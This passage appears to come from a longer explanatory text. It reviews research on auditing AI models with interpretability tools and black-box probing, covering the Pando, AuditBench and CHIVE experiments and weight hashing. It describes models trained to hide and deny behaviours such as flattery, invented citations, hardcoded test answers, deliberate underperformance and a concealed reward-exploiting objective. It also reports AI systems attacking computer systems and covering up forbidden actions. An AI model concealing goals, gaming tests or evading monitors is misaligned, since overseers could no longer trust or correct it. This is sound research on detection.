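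*Circuit tracing* estimates how patterns affect one another. Researchers replace parts of the model with more readable substitutes built from sparse patterns. They use gradients to trace which patterns contributed to an output and which earlier patterns contributed to those. This produces a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. An auditor could select part of a conversation and ask what the audited model was trying to achieve there. A *natural-language autoencoder* produces a written description of the activity without needing a question. A second component tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone, and training favours descriptions that make this possible. Both tools generate text that can be fluent but wrong, so an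 auditor needs evidence that it is faithful, just as she would for the model's own explanation.

Researchers are still improving these methods. The Jacobian lens, a recent tool from Anthropic, averages gradients over many positions in many texts to find which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their new version mostly discards those positions and reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

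### A test with 720 planted rules

An auditor with one of these tools may succeed only because she also asked the model good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the questions. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car or violate a safety policy. Each version was given ten features per decision and followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of them. A third of the versions were trained to state their true reasons, a third were trained to state false ones, and a third were not trained to give explanations.

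The auditor was itself a language model, GPT-5.1. It saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another language model applied that rule to 90 more cases. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the prediction matched the model's decision:

| What the auditor had besides ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
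|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| A sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching refines the gradient method by changing how the signal passes back through the network's layers, to reduce distortion. It gave the best results when the model's explanations of itself were not truthful. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked better than using any of the tools.

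The gain from relevance patching was larger for identifying which features the rule used. On a measure that rewards naming the right features and avoiding wrong ones, the auditor scored 78.4 percent with relevance patching and 61.6 percent with examples alone. But knowing the features doesn't reveal the cut-offs, and for rules with four features, accuracy was only 60.8 percent even with relevance patching.

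Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I measures how much information the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the auditor could already work out from the examples and the stated reasons. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain can't exceed ten percentage points. If the tool only repeats what she could work out anyway, I is zero and she gains nothing.

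### Why gradients tracked the decision

A model that reads ten features has internal activity related to all ten, including those its rule ignores. An auditor who reads that activity will find plenty of information about a car's colour even if colour doesn't affect the answer, just as she would find the savings pattern in the two-unit network. A gradient measures the effect on the answer, so it tends to be small for a feature the rule doesn't use. The researchers took gradients of the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", which changes smoothly, unlike the answer itself.

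The researchers checked this explanation using the scores each tool gave to each feature in the car-buying models. With relevance patching, the identity of the feature explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that feature explained a further 55.5 percent. With the logit lens, a simple tool that converts activity in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there, the identity of the feature explained 46.8 percent, and whether the rule used it added 2.3 percent. With the sparse autoencoder, whether the rule used the feature added at most 2.1 percent.

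The experiment does not settle how much white-box access helps. One black-box program in the comparison searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. It had an advantage because it was designed for rules that were trees. Its accuracy was 77.1 percent for the models without explanations and 78.5 percent for those with false ones, and the second figure was almost as good as relevance patching. The examples were also random, whereas a real auditor can choose each question based on the last answer, so white-box tools might add less for her.

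Using the existing tools better doesn't seem likely to make audits much more accurate. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The best version was only one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Real models don't have a secret decision tree, so Karvonen and colleagues tested readout tools on odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. They turned the results of prompt-editing experiments from their pipeline, CHIVE, into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. In one of these experiments, renaming a function's inputs stopped Gemma from misstating the function's range. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

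Claude Opus 4.8 then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about one Gemma model, they changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers got the same result with a second model under investigation and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for the tools, but this didn't help either.

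The tools' outputs sometimes led Opus to the right answer, for example by revealing that the model had memorised something, but misled it about as often. The outputs almost always mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour, but lacked the connection between the two. Among the claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6 percent.

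This fits the *Pando* result, since all three tools read activity and none measures its effect on the output. Karvonen and colleagues barred interventions because changing the prompt or the activity would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict, so their result is not evidence against gradients or interventions. An auditor who can edit the prompt can also run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The result is more worrying for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected a test without writing that down. Researchers can't check a tool's answers to those questions, and they have less reason to trust them if the tool fails on questions they can check.

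### Why planted secrets are easier to find

Earlier experiments had given more encouraging results. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. It also mentions a different experiment in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify deliberately underperforming models. This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument.

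Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts.

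The agent did best with black-box tools that used a second language model to generate many varied prompts. Its success rate rose to 58.0 percent with tools that had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and to 53.2 percent with tools that had it write the user's next message instead of its own. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour. An auditor can't make a model continue raw text or write the user's messages in an ordinary chat window, so she would have to negotiate for more control over the input than customers get.

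The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour:

- In models that had learned it from documents describing it, and had received the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent.
- In models that had learned it from example conversations, with the same training against confessing, they made almost no difference.
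- In models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did worse with white-box tools than without them, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Karvonen and colleagues cite Marks's experiment and *AuditBench* as evidence that such tools clearly help with planted behaviour. They overstate the *AuditBench* results, which are more mixed, but their explanation for the contrast with natural behaviour is convincing. Training a model on one narrow thing can leave unusual content in its internal activity that doesn't come from the prompt. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret. An auditor could find the word by looking for concepts that were active just before the model replied but appeared nowhere in the conversation.

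When Gemma misunderstood a function, by contrast, the names "max" and "min" in the prompt caused the mistake, so finding those names in the model's activity revealed nothing unusual. Something a developer has deliberately hidden in a model might stand out as the secret word did, although stronger concealment seems to make the tools less useful. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour that emerges more diffusely in training may be harder to find than anything in their collection.

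The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model hardcoded the answers to tests so that its programs appeared to work. A sparse autoencoder found patterns related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never identified the hardcoding. In another setting, researchers altered the model's activity to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, the agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

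### Sound conclusions, irrelevant evidence

Auditors must cite evidence in their reports. Yoo tested this step by having a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify who was obliged to do what, and cite evidence. For some reports, Yoo gave Qwen internal evidence about how another model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage, including sparse-autoencoder labels and logit-lens readings. In a control condition, Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence from a different passage.

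Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. High scores are good except in the last column:

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

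In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these reports, the model had understood the passage but supported its conclusions with evidence about something else. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have approved most of them.

The number of citations did not indicate a report's quality, because reports cited about ten items each whether they had the right internal evidence or the wrong evidence. The model most often cited the readable labels on sparse-autoencoder patterns, using 93 percent of those available when they belonged to the case and 96 percent when they didn't. In a separate experiment, Yoo intervened on Gemma's activity and found much less to support such citations. Changing the activity at a few layers affected the answer for one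 of two kinds of legal judgement, but the effect disappeared when Yoo framed the prompt differently. There was no reliable effect for the other kind.

The study is limited because both models were small and Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The passage also contained the answer, so internal evidence had little to add, and reports that combined both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful than those based on extracts alone. But an auditor investigating a model's behaviour has no such passage to guide her, and if she cites the wrong internal evidence, a reviewer may have nothing to compare it with. Anyone can easily reuse Yoo's control by swapping in evidence from another case and checking whether the conclusions change.

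### What internals are good for now

Companies increasingly want evidence from models' internals even though the tools are imperfect. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work and now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

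Lindsey writes that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators want to know why. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

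Readouts of a model's internals can suggest what to test. In *AuditBench*, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditing agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with the chat interface alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The patterns from the autoencoder prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then confirmed the behaviour through ordinary questions.

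Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors often need readouts of a model's internals when they already have a specific behaviour to explain. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and asked older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Readouts are probably more useful for searching thousands of conversations for unusual behaviour that nobody has yet identified.

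Gradients save work when an input is long. Deleting each word of a 5,000-word prompt separately takes 5,000 runs of the model, but a gradient calculation scores all the words at once. The saving matters most when the auditor has few examples. In *Pando*, with only three examples, relevance patching was about ten percentage points more accurate than examples alone for models that didn't state their true reasons. The auditor still has to edit the highest-scoring words and run the model again, because attributions can mislead.

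Finally, an auditor can use the weights to check that she has audited the model that customers get. A standard program reduces the file of weights to a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing even one weight gives a different hash. If the audited file and the file on the company's servers have the same hash, they contain the same weights. The auditor needs to calculate both hashes herself or have independent evidence of the server file's hash, because a dishonest company could report the hash she expects.

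Models with different hashes can still behave the same way. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the file but not the decisions. Companies also compress weights to make models cheaper to run. This may change only a few answers, but the auditor would have to repeat some of her tests to find out. Matching hashes cover only the weights, so the company could still use a different system prompt, filter or threshold with its customers.
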